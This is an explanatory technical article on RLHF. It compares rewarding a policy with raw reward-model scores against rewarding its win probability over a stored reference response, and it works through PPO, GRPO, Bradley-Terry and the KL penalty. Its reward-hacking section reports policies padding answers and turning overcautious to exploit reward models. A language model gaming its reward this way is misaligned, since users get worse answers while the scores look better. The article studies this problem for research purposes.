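# Rewarding a language model for beating a fixed reference response: win probabilities versus raw reward-model scores

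## How a reward model's score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a language model on tasks such as giving advice or writing a story, where a program can't check the answer as it can for arithmetic or code. RLHF uses a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses in their place. Training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores.

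A reward model grades each response with a single number. Engineers can use that number directly as the reward in training. Or they can store one reference response for each prompt and reward the language model according to how likely its own response is to beat the reference. The effect of this choice depends on how a grade changes the language model's weights and on where the grade comes from.

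### One training step

The language model in training is the policy. For a prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability, π(y|x). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the loop that changes these probabilities. It begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes one or more responses to each, sampling a token (a word or part of a word) at a time; each sampled response is a rollout. A scalar reward model reads the prompt with one rollout and outputs one unbounded number, the raw score. The algorithm turns that score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout is than the policy's usual response to the prompt. The update then makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. In its simplest form:

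change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y|x)

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) makes the response y more probable, and the advantage A sets the size and sign of the step.

Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward for the prompt, from the raw score reduces noise in the updates. Without a baseline, if all scores happened to be positive, every rollout would get a push upwards, good or bad, and only the size of the push would differ. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline depends only on the prompt. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses is zero, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero.

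One batch usually serves for several updates. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a model for competition mathematics, describes steps of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and 16 updates before the policy writes fresh rollouts. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text, so the algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its old one and maximises

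min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from this batch once it has become 20% more likely. This limits rare tokens far more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can never reach the limit. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28.

### Two ways to compute an advantage

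Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF systems, learns its baseline. Alongside the policy it trains a critic, usually another copy of the language model, which reads the prompt and the text so far (the state s) and predicts the reward still to come, V(s). The usual recipe, Generalized Advantage Estimation, looks at how the prediction changes from token to token:

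δ(t) = R(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Here R(t) is the reward at token t, γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. As Lambert notes, nearly all RLHF implementations set γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole response. If λ is also 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out of the sum. With a single reward r at the last token, the advantage is then r − V(s(t)). For example, if the critic predicts 3 from the prompt and the rollout scores 5, the first token's advantage is 2.

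Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and their own average serves as the baseline:

A(i) = ( r(i) − mean(r(1), …, r(G)) ) / std(r(1), …, r(G))

Every token of a rollout receives the same group-relative advantage, which is the rollout's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The method needs no critic, which saves memory and avoids training one on top of a language model, for which Lambert sees no established best practice. However, it needs more rollouts per prompt.

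Dividing by the standard deviation makes a group of nearly equal responses move the policy as strongly as a group with large differences. Scores of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, for example, produce the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6. This happens even when the small differences are mostly noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps only r(i) minus the mean. Lambert points out that, at least on tasks with right and wrong answers, this gives less weight to hard questions that only one rollout in many gets right, and the model may learn the most from such questions.

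DAPO, the algorithm that gave the 2025 report its name, keeps GRPO's formula but changes other parts of the training. It averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, whereas GRPO averages within each response first and so gives each token of a long response less weight. DAPO also discards prompts on which all rollouts earn the same reward, because every r(i) then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt provides no training signal. Such ties are common when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, but exact ties are rare with a reward model's unbounded scores.

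### The tie to the starting policy

Left alone, these updates would carry the policy wherever the score is highest. Most RLHF training therefore ties it to the starting policy π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The tie is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). Training then maximises

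average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the tie. A response that the starting policy would almost never have written costs a great deal, and it has to earn a correspondingly high score to be worth it. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token before they compute advantages. GRPO normally leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty in the loss.

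DAPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from that starting point anyway. But its reward is a fixed rule, +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which its developers chose because reward models tend to be exploited. Anyone who uses the algorithm with a learned reward model therefore gives up a safeguard that was less necessary with the fixed rule.

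The effectiveness of this KL penalty is open to dispute. *ARMOR* (2026) calls it the standard defence against over-optimising a reward, but measures a gap in it. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty targets, but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when the policy stops producing outputs that the starting policy would have produced. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, accept that the penalty significantly curbs exploitation, but object that it does so by limiting what the policy can learn.

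### From human choices to a score

People are poor at putting a number on a response and much better at choosing between two. In a typical case from the PRISM dataset, a collection of human judgements on the output of many language models, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. A reward model turns many thousands of such choices into scores.

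The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(i)) gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

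Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

To build the reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token and produces one number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected response, the loss is

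−log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the model's weights to close the gap.

Nothing in this loss depends on a score by itself. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. Then

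( r(x,y) + c(x) ) − ( r(x,y′) + c(x) ) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

and every predicted probability stays as it was. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so human choices of this kind carry no information about c(x). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, put it in terms of identifiability: pairwise data can determine differences in reward and nothing else.

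Two reward models could score a better and a weaker response to each of two prompts, one asking for a poem about the sea and the other for an explanation of vaccines.

| | Poem, better | Poem, weaker | Vaccines, better | Vaccines, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Reward model B | 9 | 7 | 1 | −1 |

Model B is model A with 4 added on the first prompt and 6 subtracted on the second. Both predict that people will prefer the better response 88% of the time on either prompt, so both fit the data equally well. But model A gives the better poem and the weaker explanation the same score, 5, while model B scores them ten points apart. The constant that a real reward model adds on each prompt depends on its initial weights and on what its network happens to share between prompts. Scores may turn out to be roughly comparable across prompts, but the training objective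 doesn't ensure this. An engineer who takes the prompts with the lowest scores to be the ones the policy handles worst may just be finding the prompts with the lowest constants.

For the policy's training the constant does less damage than one might fear. It depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a baseline does and leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO removes it exactly, since all rollouts for a prompt carry the same constant and so does their mean. PPO's critic has to learn it from the prompt, and whatever the critic gets wrong ends up in the advantage as noise. Even the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective ignores it. Liu and colleagues give that solution as

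π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

### Reward hacking

A more serious problem is that the score can rank two responses to the same prompt in the wrong order. The reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, and training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes it to responses of kinds that are poorly represented in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score.

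Length is the standard example. According to the survey, the most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length. Human raters often find a complex answer hard to judge and take its length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this correlation, and the policy then learns to pad its responses with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even for reward models whose training was supposed to have removed the length bias.

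*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the open model Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO, its average response on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A second run, which scaled the reward down for longer responses, reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer responses. When the smaller Qwen3-4B was trained with plain GRPO, its responses on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Both models' responses grew under plain GRPO even though Li and colleagues had already converted the raw reward-model score into a comparison with a reference response to make training more stable.

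Gao, Schulman and Hilton first carefully measured the wider pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised against the second model. The gold score followed regular curves as optimisation increased, and the curves' coefficients changed smoothly with the second model's size.

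More recent work supports these findings and extends them. Miao and colleagues report that PPO usually brings real gains early on, then a decline as the policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses, producing redundant or overcautious responses. Wang and colleagues find the same rise and fall in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may also score highly on new prompts, because the problem is in the score itself. The training reward keeps rising, so a chart of it will not show the problem.

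Engineers can reward a rollout with its raw reward-model score, which has no upper limit and whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. They can instead use its win probability, the Bradley-Terry estimate of how likely people are to prefer the rollout to the reference response for the same prompt. This probability is always between 0 and 1. Does using it make training steadier, and does it make the reward harder to exploit?

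## What changes when a score becomes a comparison with a reference

Replacing raw scores with a comparison against a reference usually changes several things at once. Suppose training used a scalar reward model's raw score and now uses a yes-or-no judgment from a model that compares each response with the reference. The reward has a new zero point and fixed limits, the margin over the reference no longer counts, and a different model does the grading. If training then improves, any of these changes could be the reason.

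### The operations one by one

Subtracting the raw score of the reference response, y_ref, from the rollout's gives the **centred score**:

z = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

The centred score is positive when the reward model prefers the rollout, and it has no upper or lower limit. A sigmoid turns it into the **win probability**:

reward = sigmoid( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reference response as the opponent. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the reward and calls the method Preference as Reward. A rollout that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5.

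Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm as well, so the reward is log sigmoid(z). They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. Their target policy matches what remains after sampling from the starting policy and discarding every response that loses to the reference, so its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y|x) × P(good). With β = 1, this policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective if the reward is log P(good). This reward can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit, and a rollout that scores 8 points below the reference earns about −8.

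Thresholding gives the **binary win reward**, which is 1 if z is above 0 and 0 otherwise. In *Echo-N1*, a report on training a companion chatbot, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one scalar reward model to compute three rewards: the unscaled score, the model's probability that the rollout beats a fixed reference, and that probability thresholded to 0 or 1.

If the reference response scores 2, three rollouts that score 1, 4 and 8 earn these rewards:

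| Raw score | Centred score | Win probability | Log of win probability | Binary win reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 1 |

Some methods store several references per prompt. Averaging the references' scores before or after subtracting gives the same centred score, but the order matters when a sigmoid turns each difference into a win probability. Suppose two references score 0 and 4, and a rollout scores 4. Its win probabilities are 0.982 and 0.5, which average 0.741, while a single comparison with the references' mean score of 2 gives 0.881. Fu and colleagues average the probabilities, which estimates the chance of beating a reference picked at random from the set. In their helpfulness experiments, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used an estimate of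 the 85th percentile of their scores, so no single text served as the reference.

A **pairwise judge** replaces the scalar reward model. In *Echo-N1*, the judge is a language model that reasons in writing about what the user needs before it decides. The reward is 1 if the judge rates the rollout above the reference and 0 otherwise. The judge produces no raw scores to subtract, so the two proofs below apply only to scalar reward models.

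### The order of the responses stays the same

If two responses to the same prompt have r(x,y₁) > r(x,y₂), subtracting the same reference score from both gives z₁ > z₂. The slope of the sigmoid is sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)), which is positive everywhere, so sigmoid(z₁) > sigmoid(z₂). The logarithm is also increasing, and so is any average of increasing functions, so the order stays the same with log probabilities and when averaging over several references. Thresholding can give the two responses equal rewards, but it can't reverse their order.

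A response that the reward model scores too highly therefore still comes first. If the rollout that scores 8 in the table is a padded answer that deserves a 3, it still has the highest reward in every column, though it ties for first in the last one. The reference's score is the same for all three rollouts, so it can't help distinguish padding from quality.

Converting raw scores to win probabilities changes the distances between rewards but keeps the ranking of individual responses. Moving from a score of 4 to 8 raises the win probability by 0.117, while the smaller move from 1 to 4 raises it by 0.612. This can change which policy earns more on average. A policy that always writes the response scoring 4 averages 4 in raw score and 0.881 in win probability. A policy that writes the responses scoring 1 and 8 equally often averages 4.5 and 0.633. The second policy has the higher average raw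 score, but the first has the higher average win probability.

The proof covers one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the order of responses can change, because a response with a raw score of 5 may lose to its prompt's reference while a response with a score of 3 beats the reference for another prompt. This does no harm, since the reward model's training never made raw scores comparable across prompts.

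### Subtraction alone

With GRPO, subtracting the reference's score c has no effect at all, because it cancels like any other constant that a prompt's rollouts share:

( r(i) − c ) − ( mean − c ) = r(i) − mean

The standard deviation doesn't change either. The same cancellation occurs in REINFORCE leave-one-out, a method that, as Lambert describes it, uses the average reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. For the three rollouts in the table, GRPO's advantages are:

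| Reward | Rollout scoring 1 | Rollout scoring 4 | Rollout scoring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −1.16 | −0.12 | 1.28 |
| Centred score | −1.16 | −0.12 | 1.28 |
| Win probability | −1.40 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Log of win probability | −1.41 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Binary win reward | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Training on raw or centred scores makes the middle rollout slightly less likely, while training on any of the other three rewards makes it more likely. The reference matters for those three because its score determines where each rollout falls on the sigmoid. If the reference scored 7 instead of 2, the win-probability advantages would be −0.77, −0.64 and 1.41, and training would again make the middle rollout less likely.

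Fu and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Consistent with this, two linear rescalings of the scores gave much the same reward curves as the raw scores in their GRPO training runs.

Unlike GRPO, the sigmoid doesn't remove a constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to such a constant. Adding 6 to every score, for example, would turn sigmoid(−1) = 0.27 into sigmoid(5) = 0.99 without changing any predicted preference. This is why the reference's score has to be subtracted before the sigmoid is applied.

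With PPO the subtraction does matter, because the critic would otherwise have to learn each prompt's constant. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by such constants can lead PPO to make different updates, even when it starts from the same critic. The advantages would be the same only if the critic's prediction for each prompt shifted by exactly the constant added to that prompt's rewards.

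The earlier reward model scores two poems 9 and 7 and two explanations of vaccines 1 and −1. A new critic that predicts 4 for both prompts gives advantages of 5, 3, −3 and −5, so the first update makes the weaker poem more likely and the better explanation less likely. If each prompt has a reference that scores halfway between its two responses, at 8 and 0, the centred scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and a critic that predicts 0 everywhere is right from the start. Without the references, the errors would cancel over many samples, but each batch is noisier until the critic has learned. With centred scores, the critic still has to learn how far the policy's average score has risen above the reference's on each prompt.

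Wu and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their theorem. Their method drops the critic, samples two rollouts for the same prompt and trains on the difference between their scores. The constant also cancels in this difference, but unlike a stored reference, the rollout used for comparison comes from the current policy and improves as the policy improves.

### Contrastive rewards

The best-known method that subtracts a reference score without applying a sigmoid comes from *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Before PPO began, they sampled up to five responses per prompt from the starting policy, scored them with the reward model and stored the mean score. During training, they subtracted that mean from each rollout's raw score to get its reward. In the main experiments, both the policy and the reward model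 were based on Llama 7B, an early open model.

GPT-4 compared the contrastive version's responses with those of ordinary PPO, and human annotators decided the cases where GPT-4's judgment was a tie or changed with the order of the two responses. On prompts that test helpfulness, wins exceeded losses by 2.9 percentage points with one stored response per prompt, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On prompts that test harmlessness, the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7. Each set had only about 100 prompts, so the differences between three and five responses mean little. The benefit was much smaller when a separate reward model, UltraRM, compared the two methods on 500 prompts from the same dataset. The contrastive version won 49.2% of the time with one response, 52.4% with three and 54.4% with five.

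Reducing noise is the most plausible source of the gain, since the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. Shen and colleagues claim more. They argue that contrastive rewards also make the policy learn less from prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Their analysis assumes scores of 0 or 1 and a reward model that passes a bad response with probability c₀ and fails a good one with probability c₁. The average score is then

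c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(good)

The factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ already shrinks the signal when the reward model is unreliable, before anyone subtracts anything.

The experiment also changed more than the zero point. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, a common step in PPO, held back learning, so they left it out. To make up for the smaller numbers that subtraction produces, they multiplied the centred score by

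λ = running mean of raw scores / running mean of centred scores

This makes λ depend on the arbitrary zero point again, because adding a constant to every raw score changes λ. It also makes λ unstable early in training, when the policy still resembles the starting policy and the centred scores average close to zero.

They report larger improvements on prompts where the starting policy's responses scored low, and interpret these as the harder prompts. Some may be hard, but others may just have a low constant. On those, an untrained critic makes large errors, which subtraction removes.

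### The scale of the scores

The formula sigmoid(z) assumes that a lead of one point means the same thing in every reward model. A more general version is sigmoid(kz), where k is a scale factor; many papers write it as sigmoid(z/T) with a temperature T = 1/k. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which this scale equals 1. For the same three rollouts, with centred scores of −1, 2 and 6, the choice of k has a large effect:

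| k | Win probabilities | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475, 0.550, 0.646 | −1.17, −0.10, 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.269, 0.881, 0.998 | −1.40, 0.52, 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.047, 0.998, 1.000 | −1.41, 0.70, 0.71 |

When k is small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over the range of the scores, so the advantages are almost the same as with raw scores, while a large k makes them almost the same as with the binary win reward. Two teams that both reward "the win probability" may therefore be training on quite different signals if they use different values of k. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the same effect of scaling in judges that answer yes or no to a list of criteria, where low temperatures, like a large k, pushed more scores to the extremes.

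In principle, training the reward model determines the scale k. Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither. In practice, most datasets record one choice per pair, so a reward model can lower its loss by widening the score gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. How much the gaps widen depends on the length of training and the regularization used.

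Accuracy doesn't reveal the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by a positive number never changes which response scores higher. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded preference strengths instead of all-or-nothing labels. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average lead shrank to between 82% and 90% of its former size, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

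A reward model's probability is therefore *the* win probability only if the model is calibrated. Among all the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, people should prefer the favoured response 80% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured a related property in reward models from the benchmark RewardBench 2, which was how well their probabilities for the best of four responses matched the outcomes. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but this link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints.

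Engineers can estimate k from comparisons that the reward model hasn't seen. *WildReward* (2026) fits sigmoid(az + b) to the differences between scores, a method called Platt scaling. Here a serves as k, and a non-zero b has the same effect as shifting every reference's score by a fixed amount. *Remedy* (2025), which scores machine translations, chooses the scale to spread out its scores instead. Its raw scores were bunched between 4 and 6, a range that a plain sigmoid squeezes into 0.98 to 0.998. The temperature it selected, 1.8, spreads them over roughly 0.90 to 0.97. That makes good translations easier to tell apart, but it doesn't turn a score of 0.90 into a 90% chance of winning.

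A scale that fits before training may also stop fitting during it. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's win probabilities with verdicts from the language model DeepSeek-V3 throughout training. The two agreed at first, but once the predicted probability passed about 0.8, the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell. No choice of k can correct this, because sigmoid(kz) always rises with z.

### Two other things called a reference

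Many papers call the starting policy the "reference model" and give it the same subscript as the reference response. Fu and colleagues, for instance, write π_ref for the model and y_ref for a response sampled from it. The model's probabilities for the rollout's own tokens are used only in the KL penalty, and the reference response's score is used only in the win probability. A rollout typical of the starting policy therefore incurs a small KL penalty but may still lose to the reference response. The reference response also needn't come from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing responses that Gemini had rated 3 out of 5. Replacing them with better ones would lower the policy's rewards without changing the formula for the KL penalty.

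A policy that copies the reference response earns a win probability of only 0.5 and a binary win reward of 0, because it has to write something better than the reference. A perfect copy would earn the highest reward if the reward measured how closely a text resembles a model answer. The same is true in mathematics and coding, where a "reference answer" is usually the correct solution and the reward depends on whether the policy's answer matches it. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines its rewards this way.

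## The argument for rewarding wins instead of scores

Reward models are trained on people's choices between two responses, and these choices don't set an absolute scale for scores. Developers want a policy whose responses people prefer. Proponents of win probabilities therefore argue that the reward should be the chance that people prefer the rollout to some other response, and that a raw score is at best an indirect way to express that chance.

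The lack of a fixed scale for reward-model scores only partly supports rewarding wins instead. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the zero point of the scores by convention or using only the comparisons and rankings that the reward model implies. The centred score already fixes the zero point without a sigmoid, so preferring a win probability to it requires a further argument about which is worth maximising.

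### Raw scores as log-odds

If a rollout beats the reference with probability p, its log-odds of winning are log(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when p is 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. The log-odds function undoes the sigmoid, so under the Bradley-Terry model

log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

A raw score is therefore the log-odds of beating the reference plus a constant for the prompt. Training on raw scores raises the average log-odds of winning, while training on win probabilities raises the average probability. The two averages can favour different policies across prompts as well as within one. Suppose policy A beats the reference 70% of the time on every prompt, while policy B wins half the time on nine prompts out of ten and almost never loses on the tenth. A has the higher average win probability, but B can have the higher average log-odds.

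| | Nine prompts in ten | The tenth prompt | Mean win probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Policy B | 50% | 99.99999% | 0.55 | 1.61 |

Policy B leads in log-odds only because it wins 99.99999% of the time on the tenth prompt rather than 99%. At 99%, its mean log-odds would be 0.46 and policy A would be ahead on both measures. Few users would notice the difference between those two win rates, and measuring it would take millions of comparisons.

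Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both choices into one objective. The policy maximises

average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) − β × KL divergence

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed opponent, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. A stored reference is an opponent that always writes the same response. If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as with raw scores. If Ψ(p) = p, the policy maximises its win probability.

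Azar and colleagues object that log-odds reward a small gain near certainty as much as a large gain near 50%. For example, going from 99% to 99.63% earns as much as going from 50% to 73%. The problem is worst when there are few comparisons. If people prefer response y to y′ 80% of the time and five people compare them, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five choose y. The estimated probability is then 1, its log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never writes y′, however large β is. With Ψ(p) = p, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the starting policy. If the starting policy and the opponent both write each response half the time, y has an average win probability of 0.75 and y′ has 0.25. With β = 1, the optimal policy then writes y 62% of the time.

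This argument applies most strongly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RLHF is partly protected, because fitting unanimous choices perfectly would require infinite scores, which a reward model never reaches. Because the fit is imperfect, the KL penalty still restrains the policy.

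### A proof that only win rates count

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn the informal argument into a theorem. They ask how anyone could grade a policy using only a set of prompts, an opponent and the probabilities with which people choose between responses. They impose two conditions on the grade:

- **Preference-consistency.** Take a single prompt, a policy that always writes the same response and an opponent that does too. The grade must be h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response and h is some strictly increasing function.
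- **Prevalence-consistency.** Everything must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like policy 1 on 30% of occasions and like policy 2 on the rest, its grade must be 0.3 times the first policy's grade plus 0.7 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The only grades that meet both conditions have the form

average of h( P(y beats y′) )

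over the prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses. The proof is short. Preference-consistency settles the grade for each combination of one prompt and two responses, and prevalence-consistency makes every other grade a weighted average of those. Zhang and Ranganath call the result an h-win rate. With h(p) = p it is the ordinary win rate.

DPO's loss isn't a grade of this kind. A policy can lower the loss by ranking the recorded pairs better while it shifts probability to poor responses that appear in none of them, so a better loss can come with a lower win rate. Supervised training on the preferred response from each pair has a further defect, because even its ideal result falls short of the highest possible win rate. When both responses in each pair come from the original model, the trained policy's win rate over that model is

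0.5 + 2 × variance of the responses' average win probabilities

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, half are bad, and a good one always beats a bad one. The average win probability is 0.75 for good responses and 0.25 for bad ones, so the variance is 0.0625. Supervised training reaches a win rate of 0.625, while a policy that wrote only good responses would reach 0.75.

Zhang and Ranganath treat RLHF on raw scores as maximising an h-win rate in which h is the log-odds function, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds, so it meets the theorem's condition. Because the theorem leaves h open, it gives no reason to prefer win probabilities to raw scores. Both methods also rely on the Bradley-Terry model, since sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)) is the true win probability only under that model. A pairwise judge, unlike a scalar reward model, can do without that assumption.

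If the binary win reward comes from thresholding a scalar reward model's scores, responses that win 51% and 99% of the time both earn 1, so h isn't strictly increasing. If the reward instead records a randomly selected person's choice, it equals 1 with probability p, and its average is the ordinary win rate.

Prevalence-consistency also rules out some ways a developer may want to grade a policy. For example, a developer can't grade it by its performance on its worst prompt, because a minimum isn't an average. That might be a reasonable way to grade a medical assistant.

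Zhang and Ranganath also tested the choice of h. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with PPO on two datasets at four strengths of KL penalty. A separate judge model, used in place of people, labelled the data and measured the final win rate over the starting policy. No choice of h consistently gave the highest win rate. With a scalar reward model, raw scores led to a higher win rate than win probabilities in six of the eight settings. When the reward was based on the judge's exact probabilities, win probabilities did better than log-odds in seven of the eight. The final training loss predicted a run's win rate better than the choice of h did, which suggests that optimisation difficulty mattered more than the objective.

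### Whether the order of responses is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would do and accurate win probabilities would be unnecessary. As an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, they propose an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. If only order mattered in training a policy, the choice between raw scores and win probabilities would make no difference, because the sigmoid preserves order.

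That is true of best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is also true of an ideal policy with no constraints. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, every strictly increasing h leads to the same optimal policy, which writes the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Such a policy would combine policy A's results on the nine prompts with policy B's on the tenth, so nobody would have to choose between them.

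RLHF constrains the policy. The KL penalty makes it trade reward against distance from the starting policy, so the size of each reward matters. A network with limited capacity may also have to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly but the two objectives still have different optimal policies. Three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A constraint forces the policy to write the first response twice as often as the second, much as a strong KL penalty might.

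| Policy | Average raw score | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| First response two-thirds of the time, second one-third | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always the third response | 0.69 | 50.5% |

The gap is small, but it reverses the ranking. Putting responses in the correct order is therefore enough for choosing among finished ones, but it doesn't determine what a constrained policy learns.

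### Choices hide how much better a response is

Maximising wins treats every win as equally valuable. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases, so each improvement has a win probability close to 1. A policy that fixes two spelling mistakes therefore has a higher win rate than one that fixes a single medical error.

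They prove that no method that learns only from choices can avoid such mistakes. Suppose two policies differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different policies. Their recorded choices are identical, so any algorithm will produce the same policy for both, and one developer will get the wrong policy.

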